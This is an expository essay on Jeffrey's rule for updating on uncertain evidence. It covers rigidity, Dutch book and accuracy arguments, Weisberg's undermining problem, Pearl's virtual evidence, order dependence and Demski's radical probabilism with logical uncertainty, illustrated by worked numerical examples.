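# Jeffrey Conditionalization and Updating on Uncertain Evidence About AI

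## Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, and when it holds

Jeffrey's rule, or Jeffrey conditionalization, is a method for revising degrees of belief after an experience that makes some possibilities more probable without making any of them certain. It belongs to Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy in which beliefs come in degrees that obey the laws of probability. Richard Jeffrey introduced the rule in 1957 and developed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982), Diaconis and Zabell found a partial forerunner in an 1851 paper by the Oxford astronomer Donkin.

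A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The conditional credence P(A|E) is the credence in A on the supposition that E is true, and it equals P(A and E) divided by P(E). Strict conditionalization, the standard Bayesian update, sets the new credence in every proposition A to the old P(A|E) once E becomes certain.

The usual argument for obeying the probability laws is based on betting. Someone with credence .6 in rain tomorrow should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. If she also has credence .6 in no rain, she will pay 60 cents for the opposite ticket too, spending $1.20 on a pair of tickets that pays exactly $1. A set of bets that a person's own credences make acceptable, but that together guarantee a loss, is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms is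 vulnerable to a Dutch book. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts how David Lewis later extended the argument to updating, showing that a person is also vulnerable if she follows any rule other than strict conditionalization when she learns something for certain.

### The candlelight example

All of this assumes that the experience made some proposition certain, which can then be conditioned on. Jeffrey thought that much of the time there is no such proposition. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he borrows a case from Diaconis and Zabell. A record of someone reading Shakespeare is about to play, and the reader is either Olivier or Gielgud. A listener gives each a probability of about .5, then hears the voice and raises Gielgud's to about .9. Definite features of the sound produced the change, but she can't put them into a sentence, and she wouldn't recognize the immensely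 long sentence if someone else wrote it out. Diaconis and Zabell write that demanding such a list of vocal features would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process."

In *Subjective Probability*, a review of Jeffrey's last book, Fitelson (2005) points out that this contains two separate complaints: learning need not bring certainty, and the learner may have no statement that expresses what she learned.

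In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone examines a cloth in a room lit only by a candle. It looks green to her, but she admits that it could be blue, and she can't quite rule out violet. Yablo (2026) quotes the passage in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, with her numerical credences before and after the inspection. Suppose she also thinks that a violet cloth has a .8 chance of selling tomorrow, and a green or blue one a .4 chance.

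| | Green | Blue | Violet | Cloth will sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the look | .30 | .30 | .40 | .56 |
| Credence after the look | .70 | .25 | .05 | .42 |
| Chance of sale, given the color | .4 | .4 | .8 | |

The last column is a weighted average. Before the look it is (.30)(.4) + (.30)(.4) + (.40)(.8) = .56. Afterwards it is (.70)(.4) + (.25)(.4) + (.05)(.8) = .42. Jeffrey's rule thus lowers her credence in a sale even though she never became certain of any color.

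### Deriving the rule

Green, blue and violet form a partition: a set of possibilities E1, E2, and so on, of which exactly one is true. Write P for the old credences and P* for the new ones. The laws of probability alone guarantee that

P*(A) = sum over i of P*(A|Ei) P*(Ei).

This holds whatever happened between the two times, so it gives no guidance yet. Now add one assumption, rigidity: credences conditional on each member of the partition stay the same, so that P*(A|Ei) = P(A|Ei) for every A and every i. Substitute, and the result is Jeffrey's rule:

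P*(A) = sum over i of P(A|Ei) P*(Ei).

Conversely, anyone whose credences change by this formula has kept her conditional credences on the partition fixed, so rigidity is both necessary and sufficient for Jeffrey's rule. If one member of the partition, E, gets credence 1, every other term drops out and P*(A) = P(A|E), so strict conditionalization is a special case of the rule.

Becoming certain of a proposition isn't enough to justify conditioning on it. Jeffrey's textbook chapter *Probability* gives an example. Half the green jelly beans in a bag are lime and half are mint, so your credence in mint, given green, is 1/2. You draw a bean and see that it is green, but you also see its shade, and among beans of that shade mint is twice as common as lime. You are now certain that the bean is green, and your credence in mint should be 2/3. Conditioning on "green" would wrongly give 1/2, because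 you learned more than that the bean is green. It would have given the right answer if you had learned only the color, for example from a telegram with the single word "green".

Rigidity therefore holds when the experience bears on other matters only through the partition. The glimpse by candlelight changes opinions about the color, but presumably not about how well green cloth sells. If it also revealed a tear, rigidity on the colors would fail. Diaconis and Zabell give a case where there is positive reason to expect rigidity. A surgeon has credences over the eight possible success-and-failure sequences of three coming operations, and treats sequences with the same number of successes as equally probable. She then hears that another hospital did the operation 100 times with 80 successes. The news is relevant, but it carries no information about the order of her own results. She can therefore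 partition the eight sequences by number of successes, reassess those four credences, and keep the sequences within each group equally probable.

When there are finitely many possibilities, some partition always works, because each possibility can be its own cell. Jeffrey pointed out that this is useless, since it amounts to starting from scratch. The rule saves work only when the partition is coarse. Diaconis and Zabell identify the coarsest partition that works when the same possibilities have positive credence before and after the update. It groups together all possibilities whose credence changed by the same factor.

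### Why hold conditional credences fixed?

The betting argument is easiest to follow for learning with certainty. Skyrms (1993) sets out the bets in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, and the cloth example can illustrate them. A merchant has credence .3 that the cloth is green, and .4 that it will sell given that it is green. She plans to lower her credence in a sale to .3 if she learns that the cloth is green, and a bettor knows her plan. Today he sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair, for a total of 43 cents: $1 if the cloth is green and sells (12 cents), 40 cents if it isn't green (28 cents), and 10 cents if it is green (3 cents). If the cloth isn't green, she collects 40 cents. If it is green, she collects 10 cents, and the bettor pays her 30 cents for a new ticket that pays him $1 if the cloth sells, which cancels her first ticket. She receives 40 cents in both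 cases, so she loses 3 cents whether or not the cloth is green.

Armendt's *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* extended the argument to changes that stop short of certainty ("probability kinematics" is Jeffrey's name for his rule). One way to build the book uses bets on a sale that are called off unless the cloth is green. The fair price of such a bet is the merchant's credence in a sale given green. If she is sure to lower that price from 40 cents to 30 after her glimpse, the bettor sells her the bet beforehand and buys it back afterwards. She loses 10 cents if the cloth is green and nothing otherwise, and the 10-cent ticket on green again turns this into a certain loss of 3 cents.

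But the bettor has to know that the conditional credence will move, and in which direction. Someone about to look at a jelly bean can be sure that her credence in mint, given green, will shift with the shade, but neither she nor the bettor can tell which way. So the argument rules out planned, predictable departures from rigidity, but not those that come as a surprise or from changing one's mind without a plan. Many philosophers also object that losing money is a practical failing and not obviously a defect in what one believes.

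Another defense of Jeffrey's rule is that it is the most conservative way to adopt the new credences. Change is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all possibilities w of P*(w) log(P*(w)/P(w)), which is zero only if nothing changed. This sum splits into two parts. The first depends only on the old and new credences in the members of the partition, which the experience has already settled. The second is a weighted sum of the divergences inside each member. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when rigidity holds. So among all the ways to adopt .70, .25 and .05 for the colors, Jeffrey's rule makes the smallest change.

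Jeffrey did not find this a convincing justification. He argued that we already knew the rule is correct exactly when rigidity holds, so the proof instead shows that the measure of closeness is a decent one. He seems to be right, because if the glimpse also revealed a tear in the cloth, a minimal change to the color credences would be a mistake.

The choice of measure also matters. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the norm that a person should minimize the inaccuracy of her beliefs, measured by squared distance from the truth. They recover strict conditionalization from this norm, but for uncertain evidence they find that Jeffrey's rule violates it unless one assumes rigidity from the outset. They derive an alternative rule that adds or subtracts the same amount from the probability of every possibility inside a member of the partition,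 stopping at zero, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies those probabilities by the same factor.

In the cloth example, the old credence in violet, .40, consists of .32 for "violet and sells" and .08 for "violet and doesn't sell." To lower violet to .05, the rival rule takes equal amounts from both until the .08 runs out, which leaves the whole remaining .05 on "violet and sells." After one dim look, the observer is certain that the cloth will sell if it is violet, and her overall credence in a sale is .465 instead of .42. Nothing she saw supports either result. Benjamin Levinstein, replying in 2012, called the rival rule irrational and blamed squared-distance measures of inaccuracy. A logarithmic measure leads back to Jeffrey's rule. Günther describes a related defense by Eva and colleagues (2020), who minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence taken in the opposite direction, on the grounds that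 this generalizes Jeffrey's rule and minimizes expected inaccuracy. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't decide between the rules. The case against the rival rests mostly on results like the violet cloth, and so on the intuition that rigidity was right in the first place.

### Could one condition on the experience itself?

A defender of strict conditionalization could reply that the observer should condition on how the cloth looked, since she is surely certain of that even though she may not be certain that the cloth is green.

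Diaconis and Zabell showed that a change from P to P* can come from strict conditionalization on an event in some larger space of possibilities if and only if there is a number B such that P*(w) is at most B times P(w) for every possibility w. With finitely many possibilities, this condition fails only if one that had credence 0 now has more. With infinitely many, it can fail even if none had credence 0. For example, no conditioning turns a Poisson distribution into a geometric one, because the geometric distribution has so much more weight in its tail that the ratio of P*(w) to P(w) grows without limit.

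The construction behind the theorem is simple. Split each possibility into two copies, one where some extra event occurs and one where it doesn't, and pick the proportions so that conditioning on the event yields P*. For the cloth, an event will do that has probability 1 if the cloth is green, about .36 if it is blue and about .05 if it is violet. Condition on that and .30, .30, .40 becomes .70, .25, .05. (Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence takes relative likelihoods of this kind as its input.)

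So the event can be defined formally, but the proportions came from the new credences, which were what we needed to find. Diaconis and Zabell add that assessing, after the fact, how probable one would have thought the evidence beforehand is psychologically very hard, and in principle no simpler than reassessing everything. Jeffrey similarly answered that the observer can't describe the precise quality of her visual experience, and that the best available description is of its effect on her, which is that her credences after the look were .70, .25 and .05.

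Schwarz (2018) argues in *Imaginary Foundations* that this answer gives up too much. Rudolf Carnap asked Jeffrey in their 1957 correspondence where inputs such as .70, .25 and .05 come from. Philosophers now call this the input problem, and Schwarz thinks nobody has found a plausible solution. Suppose one look at a tablecloth in a dim room raises the credence in green from .3 to .6. A second look from the same spot should add almost nothing, while an equally inconclusive look from another angle should count for more. Jeffrey's rule applies to whatever new credences are supplied, so it can't distinguish these cases. Given rigidity, the rule follows from the probability calculus alone, so Schwarz thinks it may add nothing to the demand for coherence.

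His own proposal is to design a robot that stores how probable each signal is in each environment and conditions strictly on the signal it receives. The robot's camera can't distinguish a red cube in white light from a white cube in red light, since both produce the same signal. The robot needn't understand the signals, which can be bare tags such as "A" and "B" as long as distinct signals get distinct tags. This is a good answer for a robot whose designer can write down those probabilities, but it is less help to someone who has just heard a voice and thinks it is probably Gielgud's.

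The input problem matters in practice. In *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Trpin (2019) describes cases of uncertain observation in which a person who follows the rule will predictably become nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

### Weisberg's undermining problem

In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raised what has become the most discussed objection to the rule. It follows directly from rigidity. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* gives a clear version. A coin flip has determined whether a cube is red or green. An independent die roll has determined whether the lighting is normal (credence .9) or a trick light that can make anything look any color (credence .1). Sabeen looks at the cube, and it appears red.

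1. Before looking, Sabeen regards the color and the lighting as independent. Her credence in trick lighting is .1 whether or not the cube is red.
2. The look raises her credence in red, say from .5 to .95, and she applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red, not red."
3. By rigidity, her credence in trick lighting is still .1 given red and still .1 given not red. The two remain independent.
4. She now discovers the trick light. Because of the independence, her credence in red stays at .95.

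That is wrong. The cube's appearance was her only reason for thinking it red, and she has just learned that this appearance is worthless as evidence, so her credence should fall back to .5. Gallow argues that treating "the cube appears red" as her evidence instead doesn't obviously help, because she might later learn that someone had slipped her a drug that makes her a bad judge of appearances.

Jeffrey's defenders mostly reply that step 2 uses the wrong partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that rigidity clearly fails on the partition Weisberg chose, and that on an appropriate one the later discovery has the effect Weisberg demands. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that if the experience affected only "red, not red," then Sabeen has formed no view about how she became more confident.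 For all she believes, it was through clairvoyance, so she has no reason to care about the lamps. Huber concludes that the problem limits where the rule applies but does not affect its validity.

What would a better partition look like? Miller argues that conditionalization is only one part of perceptual learning, and that the other part, where experience sets the new credences on the partition, need not preserve independence. In *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* he uses a partition of conjunctions, which Jeffrey had proposed for other reasons. With Gallow's numbers it works out like this:

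| | Before the look | After the look |
|---|---|---|
| Red, normal light | .45 | .90 |
| Green, normal light | .45 | 0 |
| Red, trick light | .05 | .05 |
| Green, trick light | .05 | .05 |

Her credence in red is now .95, but her credence in red given trick lighting is .5. When she finds the trick light, her credence in red drops to .5, as it should. Miller acknowledges the drawback that the modeler specified the connection between color and lighting, which was the interesting part, by hand before applying the rule.

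Gallow would rather change the rule. On his view, the evidence an experience supplies depends on which background theory is true. If the lighting is normal, the evidence is that the cube is red, and if the lighting is a trick, there is no evidence about color. His update takes the old credences conditional on each background theory together with its evidence, and weights them by the credence in the theory. For Sabeen that gives (.9)(1) + (.1)(.5) = .95, the same as in the table. The results agree because Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's, as both Huber and Miller show. In the simple version of Gallow's rule, no experience can change the credence in a background theory, although seeing a red hat ought to make red lighting somewhat more likely. Gallow has a second version that reweights the theories to deal with this.

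Yablo goes further and gives up rigidity with respect to the proposition learned. Al and Betty each toss a coin. If a sign reports that at least one landed heads, strict conditionalization is right and the credence in two heads is 1/3. But if the observer sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while a curtain hides the other, the credence in two heads should be 1/2. It is still true in this case that at least one landed heads. Yablo's "active conditioning" handles this by dividing credence equally between the observer having seen Al's coin and having seen Betty's. An orthodox Bayesian will say that the evidence was richer than "at least one heads" and that the observer should have conditioned on all of it. Yablo accepts that this is possible but thinks the full description would be bafflingly complex, much as Jeffrey did about the look of the cloth. In this example the calculation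 is still a weighted average of earlier conditional credences, but the partition is now over which coin was observed rather than how the coins landed.

None of these repairs gives a mechanical test for choosing the partition. Bradley accepts this in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005) and regards conditioning methods as tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

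### Do people's conditional credences stay fixed?

Psychologists can also test rigidity. Zhao and Osherson (2010), in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, asked participants for probability estimates about the events in Jeffrey's candlelight example. A second experiment used two further scenarios, one where fixed conditional credences seem justified and one where they don't. The answers were in "rough conformity" with Jeffrey's principle. This mildly supports the rule as a description of ordinary reasoning, but the experimenters had chosen and laid out the scenarios in advance, whereas Sabeen's difficulty was noticing that the lighting belonged in the partition at all.

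## Virtual evidence, and why the order of updates can matter

Jeffrey's rule takes the new credences on the partition as given and calculates all other credences from them. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed virtual evidence, a method in which a person instead states how much more probable her experience would be if one member of the partition were true than if another were.

Pearl developed virtual evidence for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which. Suppose a network contains the color of a cloth and whether it will sell, but nothing about how cloth looks by candlelight. The user adds a variable, "the look", with an arrow running into it from the color, and records that the look occurred. Because she is certain that it occurred, strict conditionalization applies. She doesn't have to describe the look,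 but she does need its likelihood ratios, meaning how probable the look would be given one color compared with another.

Write λ1, λ2, and so on for these relative likelihoods. The new credence in any proposition A is

P*(A) = [sum over i of λi P(A and Ei)] / [sum over i of λi P(Ei)].

The new probability of each possibility is its old probability times the λ for its color, divided by the sum of these products over all possibilities. Munk, Mead and Wood (2023) give a short proof in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*. The probability of the look given color Ei is c times λi, where c is the same for every color, so c cancels from the numerator and denominator. We therefore don't need to know how improbable that exact look was. The proof assumes that, given the color, the look is independent of whether the cloth sells.

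That assumption guarantees rigidity, because multiplying the credence in every possibility inside a cell by the same number leaves the credences conditional on that cell unchanged. Virtual evidence therefore also runs into Weisberg's problem if the modeler leaves the lighting out of the partition.

Yablo's active conditioning drops rigidity and takes new credences about how a proposition came to be true as an extra input. Two propositions that are true in exactly the same possible circumstances can therefore support different updates if different facts make them true. Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method cannot distinguish such propositions because both assign probabilities to sets of possibilities.

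### Converting one input into the other

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, traced the difference between the two methods to how a person specifies the evidence. In Jeffrey's method, she specifies its effect on her beliefs, which depends on both the strength of the evidence and what she believed beforehand, while in Pearl's she specifies only the strength.

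Dividing each new credence by the old one gives the likelihood ratios, λi = P*(Ei)/P(Ei). Multiplying each old credence by its likelihood ratio and normalizing gives the new credences, P*(Ei) = λi P(Ei) / [sum over j of λj P(Ej)]. Jeffrey conditionalization and the virtual evidence method then give the same credence in every proposition.

In the cloth example, the look changed the merchant's credences in green, blue and violet from .30, .30 and .40 to .70, .25 and .05. Dividing new by old gives likelihoods in the ratio 56:20:3. Suppose a second merchant takes the same look, but she stocks mostly violet cloth and starts from .10, .10 and .80. Multiplying by 56, 20 and 3 and normalizing gives her .56, .20 and .24. If she had copied the first merchant's final credences instead, she would have put violet at .05 and ignored what she knew about her own stock.

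Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, mentions a 2002 design by Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel for software agents that communicate. An agent applies Jeffrey's rule by replacing its own credences about a shared variable with those of the agent reporting on it. Copying credences this way makes sense if the reporting agent already has all the information about that variable that the receiving agent has.

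### What does "80% positive" mean?

Jacobs uses a medical test to show how much the two methods' answers can differ. One percent of people have a disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't. Someone reads a patient's result in the dark and is "80% certain" that it is positive. How probable is it that the patient has the disease?

The chance of a positive result is (.01)(.90) + (.99)(.05) = .0585. The probability of disease is therefore .009/.0585, or about 15.4%, given a positive result, and about 0.1% given a negative one. Jeffrey's rule averages these with weights of .8 and .2:

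(.8)(.154) + (.2)(.001) = about .12.

For virtual evidence, the 80% becomes a likelihood ratio of 4:1 in favor of a positive result:

[(.8)(.009) + (.2)(.001)] / [(.8)(.0585) + (.2)(.9415)] = about .03.

Changing the stated certainty makes the pattern clearer.

| Stated certainty of a positive result | Disease, by Jeffrey's rule | Disease, by virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5.85% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
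| 50% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The methods agree when the stated certainty is 0% or 100%. Between those values, the certainty that leaves the probability of disease at 1% depends on the method. With Jeffrey's rule it is 5.85%, the probability the reader assigned before looking. With virtual evidence it is 50%, because a 1:1 ratio favors neither result.

So 12% is right if the 80% is the reader's final credence, after she has allowed for how rare positive results are. A glimpse that takes her from 5.85% to 80% has to favor a positive result by about 64 to 1, so she must have seen the strip fairly well. 3% is right if the 80% is how reliable her eyesight is in that light, meaning she would read either result correctly four times in five. Her credence in a positive result should then rise to only about 20%.

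Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's method as improving it. A person corrects when she accepts the 80% as a new state of affairs that her old beliefs failed to predict, and adjusts her other beliefs to fit. She improves when she combines the 80% with her prior as one more piece of information. Jacobs admits that this guidance is vague. It is more practical to ask whether the number would have been different if the disease were ten times as common. A final credence would be higher, while a figure for the reliability of someone's eyesight would be the same.

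Specialists also disagree about such cases. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs 2024) describes a related puzzle that was sent to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics, 17 of whom replied. The puzzle is to find the probability that a patient has a disease after three tests give two positives and a negative. The disease has a prevalence of 5%, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) of 60%.

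If one person took all three tests and the errors are independent, Pearl's method multiplies the likelihoods, and the probability falls slightly, to about 4.3%. The update that Jacobs associates with Jeffrey averages the results of three separate updates, which gives about 7.3%. If three different people took one test each, this is the correct probability that a randomly chosen one of them is ill. Several respondents used the Pearl calculation for the update and nobody used the Jeffrey one, although some had used the Jeffrey approach in an earlier part of the puzzle, where they had to calculate how likely the three results were. The puzzle deliberately left open whether one person took all the tests, so some of the disagreement comes from different interpretations of the question rather than from the mathematics.

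### An example where the order matters

Suppose A and B are claims that tend to be true together. Someone gives probability .4 to both being true, .4 to neither, and .1 to each of the two mixed cases. Her credence in each claim is therefore .5, and her credence in A is .8 given B and .2 given not-B.

An experience leads her to set B to .6. By Jeffrey's rule, A rises to (.6)(.8) + (.4)(.2) = .56. A second experience leads her to set A to .6, which raises B a little further. If the two experiences come in the opposite order, the final probabilities of A and B are swapped.

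| | Credence in A | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | .50 | .50 |
| After setting B to .60 | .56 | .60 |
| After then setting A to .60 | .60 | .62 |
| After setting A to .60 first, then B to .60 | .62 | .60 |
| After a 3:2 virtual update on each, in either order | .66 | .66 |

The results differ because "set A to .6" multiplies the odds on A by a different factor depending on when it is applied. At the start, it moves A from .50 to .60, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. After the update on B, it moves A only from .56 to .60, which multiplies the odds by about 1.18. The same instruction therefore represents stronger evidence when it comes first. A 3:2 virtual update multiplies the odds by 1.5 whenever it is applied, and multiplication gives the same result in any order.

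When both experiences concern the same claim, the effect is much larger. Setting B to .6 and then to .7 leaves it at .7, erasing the effect of the first experience, and the reverse order leaves it at .6. Starting from .5, a virtual update of 3:2 alone would raise B to .6, and one of 7:3 alone would raise it to .7. Together they raise it to .78.

Diaconis and Zabell showed that two Jeffrey updates with fixed final credences commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order, exactly when each update on its own leaves the credences on the other partition unchanged. They call this condition Jeffrey independence. In their example, four suspects are equally likely to have committed a theft. Suspects *a* and *b* are left-handed, and *a* and *c* are women. Some evidence makes it .8 probable that the thief is left-handed, and other evidence makes it .7 probable that the thief is a woman.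 The probability that *a* is the thief ends at .56 in either order, because learning about handedness doesn't change the probability that the thief is a woman. A and B are not Jeffrey independent, because setting the credence in B to .6 moves the credence in A from .50 to .56.

### Is order dependence a defect?

It seems wrong for a person's conclusions to depend on which of two things she learned first. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, splits this complaint into two principles. The first, which he finds uncontroversial, is that the same new learning should lead to the same final beliefs in either order. The second, which he calls "profoundly mistaken", is that the same new learning should always be represented by the same final credences on the partition. As Carnap had already pointed out to Jeffrey in their correspondence, the final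 credences reflect all of a person's evidence, old and new, so they can't measure what the latest experience added.

In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that its input was only what had been newly learned. For each member of the partition, he took the geometric mean of its Bayes factors (new odds divided by old odds) against every member, including itself. If A goes from .5 to .6, this gives about 1.22 for A and .82 for not-A, a ratio of 3:2. Field's version is therefore virtual evidence on a particular scale, and updates with fixed values of these numbers give the same result in any order.

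But Field also took the logarithms of these numbers to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus on the observer. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that the same stimulus would then have the same effect every time. Ten identical glances at a cloth, each with a factor of 1.5, would raise the credence in green from .5 to above .98, although there is hardly anything left to learn after the first glance.

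Wagner thinks this example wrongly led philosophers to ignore Field's mathematics. The formula works just as well if the numbers measure what the person learned instead of what hit her retina. The Bayes factor for a second identical glance should then be close to 1. This is a fair answer to Garber, but someone then has to judge how much each new glance adds to the previous ones. Virtual evidence includes that judgment in the calculation but doesn't make it easier. The .66 in the example above likewise assumes that the two experiences were separate sources of information.

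Jeffrey made a mistake in a 1988 paper when he tried to simplify Field's approach by using the ratio of new to old probability, known as the relevance quotient, instead of the ratio of odds. A relevance quotient can't be applied to every prior, since a quotient of 2 would turn a credence of .6 into 1.2. Wagner shows that in Jeffrey's own numerical example, carrying the quotients over to the reverse order produces "probabilities" of 21/38 and 21/46, which sum to 441/437, slightly more than 1.

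When Jeffrey became aware of the problem, he fixed it by dividing by the total after each step. He never discussed this fix in print, but Wagner documents it from their conversations in the late 1990s. Both orders then give the same result. The quotients no longer match between the orders, but their proportions, which are Bayes factors, do. Wagner concludes that Bayes factors are the right way to represent what someone learns from new evidence alone. Under a mild condition on how the two partitions overlap, matching Bayes factors are necessary as well as sufficient for two updates to commute.

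Marc Lange defended the original rule, without changing its inputs, in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (2000). According to *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019), Lange argued that swapping the inputs to Jeffrey's rule doesn't swap the experiences behind them. In the example with A and B, an experience that raises A from .56 to .60 differs from one that raises it from .50 to .60. The two sequences therefore contain different experiences, so we shouldn't expect them to produce the same final probabilities.

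Cassell replies that if Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule differ in kind from the inputs to strict conditionalization, in a way that makes them defective. On this argument, Jeffrey's rule is at fault either because its inputs don't commute or because they are the wrong kind of input.

Lange seems right that the formula makes no error, as the arithmetic above shows. Cassell's point matters when someone wants to store a piece of evidence, pass it on, or combine it with another piece later. A final credence is a poor format for that, because no one can separate the evidence's effect from the prior without knowing the prior. But someone who half-recognizes a voice on a recording, and can't say which features made it familiar, may have only a final credence to offer.

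Jacobs suggests that order dependence could even be an advantage in a model of human thinking, since people are sensitive to order. In his example, "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" brings to mind a different picture from "Bob visits Alice; Alice is pregnant." But readers usually assume that events happened in the order they are described, so the two versions convey different information.

### Choosing a method for real measurements

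Scientists often report a measurement as a value with an error attached, such as 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds, and this has the same ambiguity as "80% positive". It could mean that the true time has a probability distribution centered on 0.5, or that the instrument showed 0.5 and tends to be off by about 0.05. Munk and colleagues observe that physicists and astronomers frequently don't specify which they mean. Their 2023 guideline goes by the form of the statement:

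- If it gives a distribution for the measured quantity in light of some outside evidence, use Jeffrey's rule.
- If it gives the probability of the signal for each value of the quantity, or says that one value explains the signal twice as well as another, use virtual evidence.
- If it gives the distribution of the measured quantity for a fixed value of the unknown one is trying to infer, use "distributional evidence", a 2021 method by Tolpin and colleagues that treats the whole distribution as the thing observed.

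They offer these as proposals and not as fundamental truths. They also prove a theorem about when Jeffrey's rule is consistent with the model a person started from. Let y be the measured quantity, s the signal, and q(y|s) the credences she adopts after s. Jeffrey's rule is consistent with her model if and only if there are signal probabilities p(s|y) such that, for every s and y,

q(y|s) = p(s|y) p(y) / [sum over all values z of p(s|z) p(z)].

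(For continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral.) A single table of likelihoods must therefore account for every set of final credences she might adopt. Virtual evidence always meets this requirement because its user supplies the table.

The medical test shows how Jeffrey's rule can fail. Suppose the person reading tests in the dark always ends up either 80% or 20% certain of a positive result. Whatever the likelihoods of the signals she might receive, her final credences, averaged over those signals, must equal her starting credence of 5.85%. But any average of 80% and 20% is at least 20%. Someone who reports only those two numbers is probably describing how well she can see, not how confident she is that the result is positive.

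The full condition is usually too hard to check, but Munk and colleagues derive simpler ones that can reveal an inconsistency. For example, the variance after the signal, averaged over possible signals, can't exceed the variance before it. If a model already predicts a time to within 0.03 seconds, a claim that every reading leaves the true time uncertain by 0.05 seconds contradicts the model.

In one experiment, a student drops a ball from 1 meter to estimate the acceleration due to gravity, g. Her prior for g is uniform between 8 and 12 m/s², and she allows an error of 0.005 seconds for air resistance and other things the formula ignores. The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, when a perfect measurement would have been about 0.45. She assumes a timing error of 0.025 seconds because she may press the button early or late. This error describes the reading given the true time, so the experiment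 is designed so that virtual evidence is correct. Virtual evidence gives a broad distribution that covers the true value of 9.81. Jeffrey's rule, wrongly applied here, gives a different distribution that also covers it. Distributional evidence gives a narrow distribution with almost no probability at 9.81, because here it amounts to treating 0.43 seconds as exact, which implies a g of about 10.8.

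The choice between Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence matters more in another of their experiments, where all the quantities follow bell curves. In one setting, the prior for the unknown is centered on −10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the report is 2 ± 2. Jeffrey's rule, which is correct here by design, centers the answer on −0.4, while virtual evidence centers it on about −4.7. In the other, the prior is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 5, the report is 2 ± 0.5, and both methods give about 1.7. The choice of method hardly affects the answer when the stated error is small compared with the prior uncertainty.

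## Belief change through thinking, in Demski's "Radical Probabilism" and logical induction

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence both start from an experience, such as a glimpse of cloth or a stopwatch reading. People also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. For example, a mathematician may become more confident in a conjecture after working on it for an afternoon.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. You might know the program but not its input, which depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might know that the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have worked out the answer. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. You can reduce it by thinking, but you can't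 find out how the coin landed that way.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow logical uncertainty. If A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then that is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. One of the paper's opening examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which then had "quite a bit of evidence" in its favor but no proof. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. By the standard laws, anyone certain of the axioms should have had credence 1 in the hypothesis all along, and the evidence mathematicians collected should have made no difference to that credence.

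### Five assumptions, three of them optional

In "Radical Probabilism" (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that Jeffrey's philosophy suits this kind of belief change. Radical probabilism is Jeffrey's view that rational belief change need not rest on anything learned with certainty, nor follow one update rule. Jeffrey called the opposing view dogmatic probabilism, and Demski breaks it into five assumptions:

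1. Dynamic belief: a rational person has credences that can differ from one time to the next.
2. Static rationality: at any one time, her credences obey the laws of probability.
3. Empiricism: her credences change only because she observes that some proposition is true.
4. Dogmatism of perception: she gives an observed proposition credence 1.
5. Rigidity: her credences conditional on that proposition stay the same.

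The last two together yield strict conditionalization, and empiricism adds that nothing else may change her beliefs. Radical probabilism keeps the first two assumptions and replaces the other three with the single requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against her. Jeffrey's rule drops dogmatism of perception but keeps rigidity. On Demski's reading, Jeffrey never thought the rule was compulsory.

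A bettor can exploit someone who drops rigidity only if he knows in advance which way her conditional credences will shift. Demski calls an update that does not satisfy rigidity a fluid update. His example is someone who imagines seeing a convincing proof that P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. She has no plan for how she would update and would have to think about it. By contrast, someone who has decided to conclude that she is hallucinating if little green men land in her yard does have a plan, and the betting argument applies to it. If a bettor can predict someone's update when she can't, he can take her money, but Demski doesn't hold this against her, since a bettor with inside knowledge can beat anyone.

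Demski says he can't imagine caring much about any of this without logical uncertainty. An AI system updates by some formula, but someone who knows the formula may still be unable to predict the update, because predicting the result of a long computation means running it. If knowing the formula were enough to predict the update, rigidity would return.

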